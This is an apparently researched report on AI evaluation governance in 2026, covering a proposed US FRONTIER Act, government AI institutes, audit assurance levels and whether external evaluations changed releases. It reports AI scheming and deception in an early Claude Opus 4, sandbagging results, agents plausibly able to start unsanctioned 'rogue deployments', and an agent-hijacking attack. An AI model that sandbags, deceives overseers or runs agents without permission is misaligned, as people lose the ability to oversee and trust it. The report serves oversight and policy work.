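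The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than \$1 billion in damage. Help with a weapon counts only if the same help isn't publicly available from a source other than an AI model. Showing that a model answers questions about pathogens correctly is therefore not enough. An evaluator would need to compare people who use the model with people who have the internet but no model, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and such trials are slow and expensive.

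The bill's incident reporting rules also exclude some evaluation results. Developers would have to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, but not when this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The exception prevents large numbers of reports about staged situations, but it also means that a finding like Apollo's sandbagging results would be left to the company's framework and its IVO, however alarming the behaviour was.

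If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The IVO itself would not have a veto. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

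This test of imminence is hard to apply to capability evaluations, which can show that a model could help someone attack a power grid, but not that anyone is about to try. The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That could cover any model with such a capability, or it could require the Secretary to wait for signs of an actual attack or escape, in which case a pre-release evaluation would rarely be enough. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

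Developers would choose and pay their own IVO, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would put an IVO's licence at risk if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO could also lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. The exception for ignored advice protects honest verifiers, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness as a later defence. The penalty for inadequate safeguards also depends on failures coming to light, so it is weak protection against rare catastrophes, since a careless verifier might work for years without one.

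An IVO would apply a loose standard, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No capability evaluation can establish this, because the answer also depends on how valuable the benefits are and how likely an attack is.

In September, OpenAI endorsed a bill that would make third-party reviews mandatory (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill had not become law by December and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

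The bill's July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits and transparency. Trahan's revision, which she outlined on 19 November, would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The difference is considerable for Illinois because the original wording was aimed at laws like SB 315.

### What the government institutes do now

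AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or prevent its release, so, like METR, it depends on agreements with developers. Unlike METR, it reports its findings directly to ministers rather than through a company's press office. Its role in British governance is therefore to inform the government and help developers fix the problems it finds.

The American institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until October 2026, has had a less settled role. A June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have established it in law and had it certify the IVOs and receive their audits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The version introduced in July instead gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An institute that both licensed other evaluators and tested models would sometimes have to judge organisations it worked with.

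PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the US government has also provided for review before release, with an executive order of June 2026 that set a 30-day review period for certain frontier models. A May draft had proposed 90 days, and Trump put off signing it after industry objected. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for their lowest level of access. That could be enough for a basic test, provided the government receives the final model and the necessary access on the first day. PPC Land describes the purpose as giving the government visibility into powerful models before the public gets them, which falls short of requiring its approval for each one.

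### The Frontier Risk Report

Nearly all of these rules apply to a new model or a particular company. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, instead examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR combined evidence about what the models could do, how they tended to behave and how well the companies monitored them to reach this conclusion.

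A test tied to a release would have suited this question badly, because the agents were already working inside the companies and withholding a public launch would not have removed the danger. Evaluating over a fixed period also reduces the time pressure of a pre-release evaluation, since no company is waiting for the evaluator to finish before selling its product. Because four competitors took part, METR could describe a problem across the industry without any single company having to admit it first.

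The exercise was a pilot, and the companies joined voluntarily. METR qualified its conclusion with "plausibly", and it had not observed a rogue deployment. A minimal one would also be far from a catastrophe. The conclusion still supports inspecting internal use regularly, because the transparency report on a newly released model would not cover that use.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far they can rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. These levels overlap with the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model, but the assurance levels concern the whole company.

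At AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

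For example, METR took some of OpenAI's assurances on trust when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whereas an auditor working at AAL-4 would have had to verify them. The auditor might have reached the same conclusion as METR, but a reader who distrusted OpenAI would have had much more reason to accept it.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its surrounding software or the way people use it changes. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of them is no longer met. A report on Model X, for example, might expire when the developer adds a better scaffold or raises the token limit. An annual audit, such as the FRONTIER Act would require, could be out of date for most of the year without monitoring between audits.

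More than 40 people contributed to the paper, including staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would do the auditing. They have expertise in auditing and an interest in the demand for it. That interest doesn't undermine the classification, because a critic could use it just as well to show how little a particular audit established.

### Has an outside result changed a release?

The public record is limited and contains no well-documented case of a developer cancelling or delaying a model mainly because an external evaluator measured a dangerous ability.

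The nearest case concerns a tendency rather than a capability. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, either publicly or within Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 along with the finished model, which it had changed since Apollo's test, and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem. Apollo's advice may have made the fix more urgent, but it isn't clear that it changed the release, because Anthropic had found related problems itself and developers routinely replace early versions.

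External findings have changed safeguards more clearly than release decisions. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which was already on sale. An attack combining them could take control of what the agent could access, and it succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. METR's recommendations for gpt-oss led OpenAI to improve its training data and tests but did not change the decision to release the model.

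A flaw in a safeguard is easier to act on than a dangerous ability. An engineer can reproduce the attack, block it and test the fix. If a model is too good at designing pathogens, the company may have to retrain it, restrict who can use it or give up a product in the last weeks before a launch.

External evaluations may also have had some influence that the record does not show. A developer that delays a model after a worrying result has little reason to announce the delay, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the evaluator from disclosing it. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by stating, for each release, what external evaluators recommended and what the company did in response. Without such statements, the public cannot tell whether evaluators raised no serious objections or raised some that developers quietly accepted or ignored.

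### False assurance

Critics of evaluation-based governance fear that a clean result will make a dangerous release look responsible. Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities supports this worry. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing, but their claim that audits will enable more confident investment and deployment adds to the worry, because confidence is a benefit only if it is justified. A weak audit does harm if it persuades a hospital or an army to adopt a model it would otherwise have avoided.

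Evaluators reply that without external evaluation, companies would release models based only on their own tests, which would be worse. Evaluators can also tell readers how little they can conclude from a result, as US AISI and UK AISI did with o1. Assurance levels would give readers similar information in a standard form.

Warnings about the limits of an evaluation help less than evaluators might hope, since a minister or a customer may remember only that the model passed. It is safer to treat successes and failures differently. A model's success at a dangerous task can be enough to trigger safeguards, but a failure should count as only one part of an argument that also covers elicitation, safeguards and what the evaluator could not see. This approach avoids treating a lack of evidence as permission to proceed, though it can still miss abilities that nobody tested for.

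### Elicitation as capabilities research

Elicitation makes agents more capable, so an evaluator that publishes a better scaffold may help the people it worries about. For example, anyone could copy the manuals and rules that helped agents so much in ClawsBench. New tests can also speed up development, because developers need hard tasks with a reliable scoring program for reinforcement learning.

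How much this matters depends on what developers would have discovered anyway. Developers have far more staff and computing power than external evaluators, and they profit directly from better agents. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training helped far more than METR's scaffold work. An evaluator is unlikely to stay far ahead of the industry on general-purpose scaffolds for long.

The objection is stronger for specialised dangerous work. A company selling office software has no commercial reason to find the best way to get help with a pathogen, so an evaluator might well be the first to find it. But an evaluator can publish the result without publishing the method. It can report the score and the amount of effort, give the details to the developer and a government institute, and keep the tasks private. This secrecy makes the work harder for other researchers to check, so it is justified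 only for a small number of dangerous techniques.

### Moving the threshold

A developer that sets its own threshold can change it when a model gets too close. If the threshold is a vague phrase such as "meaningful help", the developer may instead be able to decide, after seeing a score, that the help was not meaningful. METR could not check for this with gpt-oss because OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds for biology. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

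Some changes to a framework are legitimate. If METR had kept its one-hour threshold from 2024, it would have classed models as dangerous that it later had good reason to think were not. Evaluators learn what a score means by comparing it with how models behave in use, and they can correct early mistakes only if the framework can change.

When a developer changes its framework, the timing and the reasons matter more than the change itself. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. These rules expose changes of wording to criticism but do not prevent them. Because the 30 days run from the change, the explanation may arrive after the model is on sale. The rules also do not cover a developer that keeps the wording but interprets it more leniently.

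A developer could close most of this gap by telling an external evaluator, before testing begins, its numerical thresholds and which results would change its mind. If disclosure would help someone game the test, the evaluator could keep the numbers confidential until testing is over. The developer could still move a threshold, but the evaluator would know, and under an agreement like METR's with Anthropic, the evaluator could tell the public.
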